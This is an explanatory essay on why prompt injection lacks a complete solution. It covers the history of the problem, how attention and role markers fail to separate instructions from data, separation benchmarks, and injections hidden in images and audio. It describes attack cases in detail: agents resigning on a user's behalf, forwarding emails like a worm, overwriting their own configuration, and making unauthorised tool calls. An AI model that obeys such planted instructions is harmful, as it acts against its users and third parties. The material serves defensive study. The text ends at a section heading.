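# Why prompt injection has no complete solution, and what demonstrations of it prove

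## What prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An outsider plants instructions in material that the software will give the model, such as an email, a web page or a job application, and the model follows them as though they came from the developer or the user. The attacker only needs the model to read the instructions, and does not have to break into anything. Security researchers have known of the problem since 2022. At the Infosecurity Europe conference in 2026, Ariel Fogel of the software-security foundation OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

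### Models, tokens and tools

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The software then picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Chatbots produce all their text this way. Developers also train the model on examples of requests and good responses, which is why it answers a question instead of continuing it.

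A model's context window is the single sequence of tokens it reads when it produces its next output. In a commercial product, the user's question is only part of this sequence. The sequence usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, for example that the model works for an airline and should discuss only flights. The system prompt is followed by the earlier turns of the conversation, the latest question, and any documents the software has fetched.

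Some of a model's output is meant for other software. The developer lists the available tools, such as web search or an email account, in the context window. To use one, the model writes a structured output called a tool call, which the surrounding software recognises and executes. The software then adds the result to the context window, and the model continues. A system in which a model chooses and carries out actions this way is an agent.

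Prompt injection is more dangerous in agents, because a misled agent can also take harmful actions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests of Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for its user. An automated attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

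### Attackers and victims

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions in content that has no authority to instruct it. The model should treat text from the developer or the user as trusted instructions and obey it. Everything else in the context window is untrusted content, which the model should use only as information.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) illustrates this with a recruiter whose software tells a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as a command. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the model and the harm falls on its user, here the recruiter (and on the honest candidates).

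In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into an application where the developer expected only material to work on. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Strangers wrote tweets containing instructions that got the bot to threaten to overthrow the president and to disclose its own prompt, which told it to be positive about remote work. The attackers were the bot's users, and the victim was the company whose name was on the account.

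A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the rules the developer has set for the model, such as a ban on explaining how to build weapons. A typical method is to describe a fictional scene in which the model has no restrictions. The user gets what they wanted, and any harm falls on the developer or third parties.

Usage varies. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) also applies "prompt injection" to users who get round content restrictions, while OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes the Twitter case. The same wording can be used in both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which differ in who wrote the text and at whose expense. When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, it ended the session if a user typed jailbreak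 text but complied when such text reached it through a web page.

### Origin of the term

The first known report of prompt injection was private. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company found the weakness while using GPT-3 for classification tasks and wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble did not publish the correspondence until 22 September. This is the company's own account, but Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, also reports that Jon Cefalu told OpenAI about the weakness in May and that Riley Goodside made it public in September.

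Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate an English sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to ignore the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. He then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and that it must not follow them, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

The programmer Simon Willison named the trick "prompt injection" a day after Goodside's post. Companies were already selling products that joined a fixed instruction to whatever a customer typed, so Willison argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that the trick was a security exploit and should be named as one. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

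In all these cases the attacker typed the instructions into the model directly. Greshake and colleagues studied attacks in which someone else is using the model, and coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. An attacker could leave instructions on a web page for a search to retrieve, send them by email, or trick users into copying and pasting them. To test this, they built a chat application on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model and gave it mock search, email, address book and memory tools. The tools returned prepared content, so no real system was at risk. The researchers also tested Bing Chat by placing instructions in a part of a web page's source that browsers do not display and opening the page beside the chatbot.

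In one Bing Chat session, a tester posed as a journalist and asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked personal questions, got a name, and urged the tester to follow a link that contained the name in scrambled form. The planted text had set the goal and instructed the chatbot to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but it had not specified any technique or topic. In a mock email application, the model read a poisoned message, looked up the user's contacts and sent the message on to them, as a computer worm would. In another test, the injection survived a reset because the model had stored part of it in memory and read it back later.

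The injections worked less well on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The examples are qualitative, with no count of how often attacks failed, and the products, from early 2023, are long out of date. But the examples did establish that retrieved text could steer a model in a working commercial product, which until then had been a conjecture.

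### The comparison with SQL injection

The name echoes SQL injection, a much older attack. Programs query databases in SQL, and a careless program builds its query by joining some fixed text, whatever the visitor typed into the username box, and a closing quotation mark. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the username early, and the database treats the rest of the entry as another command. In Willison's illustration, that command deletes the table of users.

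A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program sends `select * from users where username = ?` and supplies the username separately. The database treats whatever replaces the question mark only as a value to compare with the names in the table. If a visitor types quotation marks or a series of commands, the database just looks for a user with that name. This protects against every possible entry without anyone having to recognise an attack, because what the visitor types can't change what counts as a command.

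Willison first hoped for something similar, a way to send GPT-3 an instruction and a block of data in separate fields. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted "instruction" and "input" separately, and that injections in the input still worked. Goodside tried the older remedy of quoting, presenting the text to the model as a marked-off string, but another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, soon found an attack that got past it. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

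The NCSC has since warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection does harm. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that people with experience of web security hear "injection" and assume that a familiar kind of fix must exist. He argues that a database already separates instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query, and that parameterised queries enforce this separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the data for it, or scan for attacks, but on his account each of these measures adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain.

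He concludes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. This is an expert's inference from how current models work, not a proof, and it does not cover designs that nobody has built yet. But it does put the burden on anyone who sells a product that "stops" prompt injection to explain where the missing boundary comes from.

David C prefers to describe a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, a user who may not open the payroll file asks a printing service to print it, and the service prints it because it has permission to read every file on the shared machine. The fix in ordinary software is to make the service check the permissions of whoever made the request. An agent that reads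 email is also a deputy, since it has its user's permissions and takes in text from strangers, but the same fix fails because the model cannot reliably tell which party a request came from.

Describing the model as a confused deputy has practical consequences that are easy to miss when the problem is called "injection". If the deputy will sometimes be confused whatever anyone does, the designer has to decide what it may do when that happens. David C's rule of thumb is to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. He adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He fears that companies will otherwise repeat the decade of breaches that SQL injection caused.

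### What would count as a complete solution

A complete solution, by the standard parameterised queries set, would guarantee that the model never follows an outsider's text as an instruction, whatever that text says, including things nobody has thought of yet. It would also have to leave the product useful. A model that never reads email is safe from malicious email, but it is useless as an email assistant. Blocking one consequence of an attack is a narrower guarantee. Software that cannot send money will not send any, even if an email misleads the model inside it, but the model may still follow the email's instructions in other ways.

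A low failure rate is an average over some collection of attacks, and it doesn't guarantee that an attacker who keeps trying will fail. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.05%, a thousand attempts would give the attacker a 39% chance. This calculation only illustrates how much a small *p* differs from zero over many attempts, because real attempts are not independent. A model may block one line of attack every time, and a capable attacker will drop that line and refine whatever nearly worked.

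OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 post on Atlas that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Its stated aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) extends the comparison with scams to customer support. A company expects that customers will sometimes deceive its support staff, so it caps the refunds any one employee can grant.

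The news site The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. There is at least one large difference. A prompt injection attacker can rehearse on a copy of the victim, which few fraudsters can do. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red practised against a simulation of the agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

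Developers have reported much better figures since that December statement. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026 after training against GPT-Red, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which is the one-in-two-thousand rate used in the calculation above. OpenAI describes this as a gain in robustness and makes no promise about attacks that GPT-Red did not find. Anthropic was similarly cautious about its earlier model Claude Opus 4.5. It said that a 1% attack success rate was still a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune, and it did not claim to have solved the problem.

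The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* comes closest to claiming that the problem has been solved. The article reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. That result depended on two additional layers of software, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could still plausibly have produced no successes. They are not a random sample, however, because an attacker chooses text that works.

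## How a language model mixes instructions and data

Suppose the user of an email assistant opens a message from a supplier and types "summarise this email". The message is about a delivery that has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. Further down, it includes a one-sentence request for any AI assistant that handles the mailbox to forward the customer's latest invoice to an outside address. The user wants to know about the delivery, and perhaps about the odd request, but does not want the invoice forwarded.

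### From the request to the prompt

At this stage the application still keeps text from different sources separate. It stores the conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. OpenAI's Harmony format has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool. In the example, the developer's message describes the email assistant and lists its tools, and the user's message contains the three-word request. The email arrives as a tool message because a tool fetched it from the mailbox.

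A model can't take in a list of messages, so a short piece of software called a chat template joins them into one continuous text, with markers at the boundaries. The markers are only a convention shared by the template and the model's training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, warns that two models built from the same base model may use different markers.

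In a sample prompt that IBM hosts with a copy of OpenAI's software, each message consists of a start marker, the name of its role, a second marker, the text, and an end marker. In this format, the prompt for the example would start with the developer's instructions, followed by the user's three words and the model's earlier call to the mailbox tool. The whole email, including the sentence about the invoice, would come next, between the markers of a tool message. The prompt would end with a start marker and the word "assistant", after which the model writes. From here on, only these markers and role names record who wrote what.

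### Tokens, embeddings and attention

The software next cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The number identifies a row in the model's embedding table, which holds a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) for every token in the vocabulary. An ordinary model uses the same row for a token whether the developer, the user or a stranger wrote it. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that gives instructions and data different embeddings.

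The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the sequence. At the position where the next output token is due, the layer computes a score *sₜ* for every position *t* up to that point, which measures how relevant that position is. It converts the scores into weights:

*aₜ* = exp(*sₜ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Each position also supplies a vector *vₜ*, and the result of attention is the weighted sum of these vectors, *o* = Σ *aₜvₜ*. (A real layer does this many times in parallel with different learned scores.) If *T* is the set of positions with trusted text and *U* the set with untrusted text, the sum splits into two parts:

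*o* = Σ *aₜvₜ* (for *t* in *T*) + Σ *aₜvₜ* (for *t* in *U*)

The first part carries the user's request and the developer's instructions, and the second carries the email. The formula treats both the same way. The second part can be large even when each weight in it is small. For example, an email of 400 tokens, each with a weight of 0.1%, supplies 40% of the total weight.

Software could set the second part to zero by masking the email's positions, but the model would then write the same summary for every email. The new delivery date, for example, reaches the output only through the positions in *U*. Masking only the sentence about the invoice would work, but something would first have to recognise that sentence as an unauthorised instruction, which is the original problem. A good summary might also mention that the sender asks for an invoice. To write that, the model has to process the sentence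 as a request, and it needs much the same information to report the request as to comply with it.

The split is also imperfect, because *T* and *U* separate positions rather than sources of information. In models of this type, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the email doesn't affect the text before it. But the final "assistant" marker, which the application wrote, comes after the email, and from the second layer upwards its vector already contains information from the email. The same is true of each word of the summary once the model has added it to the sequence.

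*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used a split like this to measure influence inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained two incompatible demands. For example, the system prompt asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. Zeng computed how far each token's attention contribution raised or lowered the score of the first output token, then added up the contributions for each demand. The system prompt's share was at least as large as the user's in only 6.5% of cases. In another set of prompts, both demands were in the user's message, and one came with a claim that most people supported it. That demand's share was at least as large as the other's in 71% of cases. The method gives a partial picture because it covers one output token and leaves out indirect routes through other positions, but in this model a phrase about popular opinion gave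 an instruction more influence than the system role did.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the output position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The first token of a summary and the first token of a tool call are both in that list, so the model can begin either one. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) give an example without an attacker in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*. They told Microsoft's Phi-3-medium to summarise some emails and never to act on commands found in them. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked for a reply confirming attendance. The model wrote a tool call to send the confirmation.

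### What role markers can and cannot do

When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the program's permissions and refuses if they are missing. The check runs outside the program, so the program cannot override it. Role markers have no comparable check. A marker is a token with an embedding, it contributes to the attention sum like any other token, and any effect it has comes from the examples the model saw in training. OpenAI's documentation ranks the roles for cases of conflict, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. That ranking describes how the model is supposed to behave, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Some templates don't distinguish all the roles. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models, one of which, Google's Gemma-3-27B, has no separate system role. Its template adds the system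 text to the user's message.

Applications can, however, stop outsiders from forging markers. If a marker were ordinary text, the supplier could type one into the email to end the tool message early, then type another to open a false user message. This would work like the stray quotation mark in SQL injection. The application therefore reserves the marker tokens so that only the template can insert them. If the email contains characters that look like a marker, the software breaks them into ordinary tokens with different numbers.

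Reserved markers guarantee less than a parameterised query does. A database treats everything passed as a parameter as data, so protecting the boundary is enough. Reserved markers keep the supplier's sentence inside the tool message, but the sentence still feeds into the same sum as the user's request. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that the provider controls the markers while the attacker controls the style of the text between them. Reserving the markers therefore doesn't reduce the influence an attacker can have through wording.

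### Why wording has so much influence

A model trained only on ordinary text doesn't answer requests reliably. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a model asked what 1+1 is may continue with another sum, as a worksheet would. Early users worked around this by typing the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced the typed labels with formal markers and added more roles as products needed them. On this account, roles began as a formatting trick and were only later used for security.

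Instruction training then teaches the model to answer requests by default. In the training examples, these requests appear throughout the context window, including in the system prompt, in early and late user messages, and before or after pasted documents. Zverev and colleagues argue that models fail to separate instructions from data partly because a model built to follow instructions has to accept them anywhere in its input.

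Training teaches a model to rely on any feature of the text that predicts the right response. Imperative verbs, questions and direct address predict it well in nearly every example. A role marker adds useful information only in examples that contain an instruction the model should not follow. Developers now train on such examples too, which gives the markers more influence, but the model's reliance on them is still a learned tendency. This training can also go wrong, as in earlier work cited by Ye and colleagues, where models trained to separate roles learned to rely on the position of the text instead.

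### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, proposed the first quantitative measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. They treat a model *g* as a function of two inputs, a task *s* and some data *d*. They then take an unrelated request *x*, the probe, and add it once to the data and once to the task. The separation score is the average difference between the two resulting outputs:

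sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here D measures how different two distributions of outputs are, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that simply joined its two inputs would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a commercial model, so the researchers check whether its output contains a word that signals it answered the probe. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" will almost always appear if the model answers the question and almost never if it only analyzes the sentiment. The practical score is based on the cases in which the word appears when the probe is part of the task. It is the share of those cases in which the word is absent when the probe is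 part of the data. A second figure, utility, is the share of all 9,160 cases in the dataset in which the model answers the probe when it is part of the task.

In the first round, the researchers put the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, without further explanation. In the second, they tried several prompt templates on each model and kept the best. The template they kept for GPT-4 marked off the task and the data and included a rule never to follow instructions in the data.

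| Model | Separation, plain | Separation, best prompt | Utility, plain | Utility, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | 83.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | 79.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 36.7% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9% | 56.9% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 62.6% | 83.3% | 59.7% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% |

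The researchers acknowledge that the plain scores are unfair to the models. Developers train chat models to follow the user's message, so a model that answers a question there is arguably doing what it was trained to do. The second round is a better test, and its results vary widely. Prompting moved GPT-4 from near the bottom to the top but did not help Gemma-7B. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to generate much of the dataset. Even with a score of 95.3%, it answered hundreds of probes that its instructions told it to ignore. Fine-tuning the open models raised their average score to 95.5% but reduced their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

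Larger or newer models did not separate instructions from data better in the plain condition. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, and Gemma-2B beat the larger Gemma. The researchers guess that a weak model struggles to do two things at once, so it does the main task and ignores the probe, while a strong model does both. If so, Gemma-2B's 73.2% partly reflects its limited ability, and its low utility is consistent with that. The researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to fix the problem.

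All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer evidence on scale is more favourable. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models 41 kinds of conflict between the system prompt and the user, such as JSON against plain prose. To isolate the effect of the system role, they subtracted a baseline measured in a control where both demands appeared in the user's message. Within Google's Gemma-4 family, the system role made no real difference in the smallest model (−3 percentage points), but added 19 points in the middle one and 45 in the largest. The effect was negative in two Llama models and one Qwen model, and Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. So the advantage of the system role can grow with size, at least in a family whose developer trains for it. But the test covered only conflicts between developer and user over format and style, not instructions that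 a stranger puts in an email.

Both experiments measure how a model treats stray or conflicting instructions that nobody has optimised. Neither involved an attacker, so a good score doesn't show how the model would fare against someone who rewrites the text until the attack succeeds.

### How models represent the source of text

When a model fails an output test, the result doesn't show whether the model has no usable internal record of where a sentence came from or has one that affects what it writes too little. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for that record directly.

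Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to estimate a token's role from the model's internal vector for that token. They used neutral web text and wrapped identical passages in the markers of each of five roles, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. Ordinary conversations would not have isolated this effect, because user text in them both carries user markers and sounds like a user. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% on average for the reasoning role with their original markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user markers. In that last case, they scored only 2% for the user role.

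User-like text in a tool message is the case closest to the supplier's email. Across four models and 200 real conversations, when the researchers put user-style text inside tool markers, it kept a user score of 76% to 88%, and its tool score never exceeded 20%. They also found that text scores lower for the system role the further it is from the start of the sequence, and that inserting system markers made no difference. This may be why long system prompts become less effective.

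These scores also predicted behaviour. The researchers hid one fixed command in random web pages, varied only the text around it, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time where the command's user score was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In a separate experiment, they gave models forged reasoning, then had another model rephrase it to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 61% to 10%. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the style directly.

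Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, but their data support the weaker claim that style outweighs the role markers when the two conflict. The markers do leave a trace in the model, because the classifiers could learn to tell them apart on neutral text. The study also covers only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the relative influence of style and markers could differ in the largest commercial systems.

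A usable internal signal would not be enough by itself, either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model that nearly always followed the user, Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict whether the system prompt or the user would prevail from the model's internal state just before it wrote anything. Their classifier was right 97% of the time, against 80% for a prediction from the type of conflict and the phrasing alone. But the signal they found only indicates which instruction the model will follow, and doesn't record which one has authority. They then tried to change the outcome by adding a vector to the internal state as the model ran. On four of the conflicts, the most effective vector raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, while the vector that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%.

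In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), both of the security vendor Operant AI, compared five internal signals on two current open models, using 2,000 prompt injections per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so guessing would score 0.5. For successful attacks, the best signal was how far attention had moved away from the trusted instruction, which scored 0.95 on Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and 0.89 on the other model. On failed attacks, it scored only 0.69 and 0.64. A classifier trained to recognise whether an injection was present showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.90 for failed attacks on Qwen3.6 but only 0.64 for successful ones.

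A model can also recognise an attack and comply anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of a smaller Qwen model in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps where an agent had met an injection and a classifier had detected this from the model's internal state. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly identified the risk but took no defensive action. This is evidence against Ye and colleagues' view that the failure is entirely one of perception. A better internal label for the source of each token would help when injected text passes for the user's, but might do little when the model has already recognised the injection.

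### When data has to instruct

Nobody wants the supplier's email to trigger a transfer of invoices, but a model that never acted on anything in its data would fail at many of the jobs people buy agents for. A user who asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe on a web page wants it to follow the recipe. A programmer who asks an agent to get a downloaded project running expects it to execute the commands in the project's setup file, even though a stranger wrote them. An employee may forward a colleague's email to an agent with the words "please do what she asks".

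In each case the user gives the content some authority but rarely says how much. The agent may follow the recipe's instruction to buy flour, but not an instruction to create an account on the author's website. The colleague might use one email to ask for both a meeting room and a copy of a confidential contract. Both requests have the same author and role marker, so even a model with a perfect record of who wrote every token would have to work out whether the employee would have wanted "what she asks" to include the contract.

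*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, compares this with older parts of computing. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which stops it from running bytes that arrived as data. That rule would be too strict for agents, which learn to use unfamiliar software from its documentation and follow links they find. Web browsers are more similar to agents because they routinely run untrusted code. But a browser usually knows which address a script came from and can confine it, whereas an agent often can't establish where an instruction came from, and its training to rank instructions only sometimes confines them. The paper notes that agents have no established rule for deciding which newly found instructions to follow.

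It adds that separation, even if achieved, would not stop every attack through data. Suppose the supplier's email contained no instructions for the assistant, only an invoice with a false account number, and the user asked the assistant to pay it. The assistant would follow the user's instruction and send the money to the attacker.

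## Instructions hidden in images, sound and screenshots

Suppose the supplier now sends the invoice as a scanned picture, and a line in the scan tells the assistant to forward the customer's files. The text of the email is harmless, so a detector that checks only text has nothing to flag. A model that can read pictures still receives the instruction.

### How images and sound enter the sequence

A multi-modal model accepts images or sound as well as text. A separate neural network, the encoder, turns the picture into vectors, and the software places these in the same sequence as the vectors of the text tokens. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, attacked an early open model of this kind called LLaVA. If *E*(*x*) stands for the embeddings of the user's text and *φ*(*v*) for the vectors of the image,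 the model *θ* computes its answer from the two joined end to end:

answer = *θ*( *E*(*x*) ‖ *φ*(*v*) )

From there, attention applies the same formula to every position, whether it holds a word or part of a picture.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs for processing sound. Some models replace each short stretch of a recording with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which gives audio tokens. Others convert the sound into vectors of the size the model needs without using a codebook, and at least one model does both.

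Rules about text tokens don't apply to images and audio. An application can reserve its role markers because they belong to a finite vocabulary. An image's vectors don't come from that vocabulary, and most match no word. Audio tokens come from a finite list, but its entries are sounds. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that the usual filters, which look for instructions or improbable text, don't examine pixels.

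Role markers may also mislead the model here. When a user attaches a stranger's picture to a question, the picture typically becomes part of the user's message, so the stranger's content is marked as the user's.

### Writing in the picture

The simplest attack is to write the instruction as text in the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this in 2023 on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and it failed on both. Newer models are much better at reading text in images.

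*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. Comet's users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. The test page contained pale blue writing on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice, and the assistant treated it as a command. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser company Brave, carried out the attack without access to any model weights. They suspect that Comet extracted the text from the screenshot and passed it to the model with the user's question, but they could not check. Brave reported the attack to Perplexity on 1 October and published the post on 21 October. The post gives no success rate and mentions no fix.

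*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well text written in images works as an attack on closed models. Each of its 100 tasks paired a document image with an ordinary question about it, and the attacker could add one line of text to the image. An attack succeeded only if the model made a particular tool call with the exact arguments. When the line described this goal in plain language, the attack succeeded in none of the tasks on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

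The researchers then stopped asking the model to switch tasks. The new line gave the words the model should begin its answer with, so the model could comply and still answer the user's question. Another model rewrote the line after each failure, with up to 1,600 queries per task. The success rate rose to 47% on Claude Opus 4.7, 47% on GPT-5.5 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack needs many queries but no access to the model's weights. Images tuned only against Claude also worked on the other two models, with success rates of 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

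When the researchers lowered the contrast until the line nearly matched the page, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to zero on both Claude and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini. Faint writing like Brave's is therefore a much more serious threat to some models than to others, at least when the model reads the image itself. To work against Claude and GPT-5.5, the line usually had to be visible to anyone who looked at the picture, though people using an agent often don't look.

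An image can also strengthen an attack made in text. Chen, Tsai and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a public chat channel where any member could send it messages, which OpenClaw wraps in warnings against injected instructions. Text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5, but adding an image raised the success rate to 90%. In the successful attacks, the agent overwrote a configuration file that it loads into its system prompt at every start, so it would later load an outsider's text as trusted instructions. The researchers also got a real OpenClaw agent, running on Gemini, to download and run a script.

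### Small optimised changes

An attacker who has the model's weights can do without writing. Bagdasaryan and colleagues searched for a change *δ* to the image that makes the model produce a chosen output *y*\*. With the limit that later work adds, the problem is:

minimise *L*( *θ*( *E*(*x*) ‖ *φ*(*v* + *δ*) ), *y*\* ) over *δ*, with |*δ*| ≤ *ε* at every pixel

The loss *L* is small when the model gives *y*\* a high probability, and the bound *ε* keeps the new picture close to the original. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how to change each pixel to reduce the loss, and can repeat this many times. Since the attacker doesn't know the user's question *x*, they use a set of plausible questions.

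The 2023 work set no bound and presented only examples, without success rates. In some examples, the model's first reply contained the attacker's instruction, which stayed in the conversation history and shaped later replies. The user could see that first reply, so the attack was not stealthy.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first looked for a picture whose vectors matched a written instruction's. They couldn't find one, because the image encoder and the text embeddings produce different kinds of vectors. An optimised picture therefore doesn't have to contain a hidden sentence in any form. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes pictures that steer a model whether or not it can read text in images. MiniGPT-4 refused a typed request to talk like a certain character but did so when steered by an optimised picture.

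In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a limited change to an image can cause real damage through an agent that works from screenshots. They attacked five open models, training a separate patch for each using that model's own weights. Each patch measured 700 by 500 pixels, and every pixel stayed within about 32 brightness levels, out of 256, of the original. They placed the patches on web pages that the agents visited during harmless tasks.

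Across 600 cases, the models produced the target command in 84.5%. The agent's software recognised it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the command had its intended effect, such as copying a private key, in 20.3%. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, produced the command every time, but it never had its intended effect. Measuring only the models' output would therefore have overstated the harm about fourfold. Even the 20.3% may be too high, because every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, which the attacker's command also needed. The patch was also sensitive to position, working in 11 of 12 trials at the position it was trained for and in none of 96 at nearby positions.

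Chen, Wang and colleagues had more success with sound. They optimised 15-second recordings, adding two terms to the loss. One penalised any departure from the natural echo of a room, so that the changes would sound like reverberation. The other rewarded changes that made the model give more attention to the recording. They trained each recording on 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 open audio models, the average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on which misbehaviour the attack was meant to cause. The rate was lowest on SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%, probably because its codebook has only 1,000 entries, which leaves little room for fine adjustments.

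The researchers also tested recordings that had succeeded on open models on commercial voice agents hosted by Microsoft and Mistral. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool calls in 58% of trials on Microsoft's agent and 65% on Mistral's smaller one. The rate was 41% on Mistral's larger agent, which has the same audio encoder as the open model but a different language model. The researchers informed both companies and report no fix.

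These agents are closely related to the open models, which probably explains much of the transfer. Optimised images did far worse against unrelated closed models. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested three methods that optimise an image on open models and then send it to Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Two never succeeded, and the third had a success rate of at most 10%. The researchers suggest that tool calls are harder to produce because every token has to be correct, and small differences between models are enough to spoil them, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to change one label. For now, a company that publishes a model's weights and sells a service built on a similar model is more exposed to this attack than a company that publishes nothing.

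### Content that appears after preprocessing

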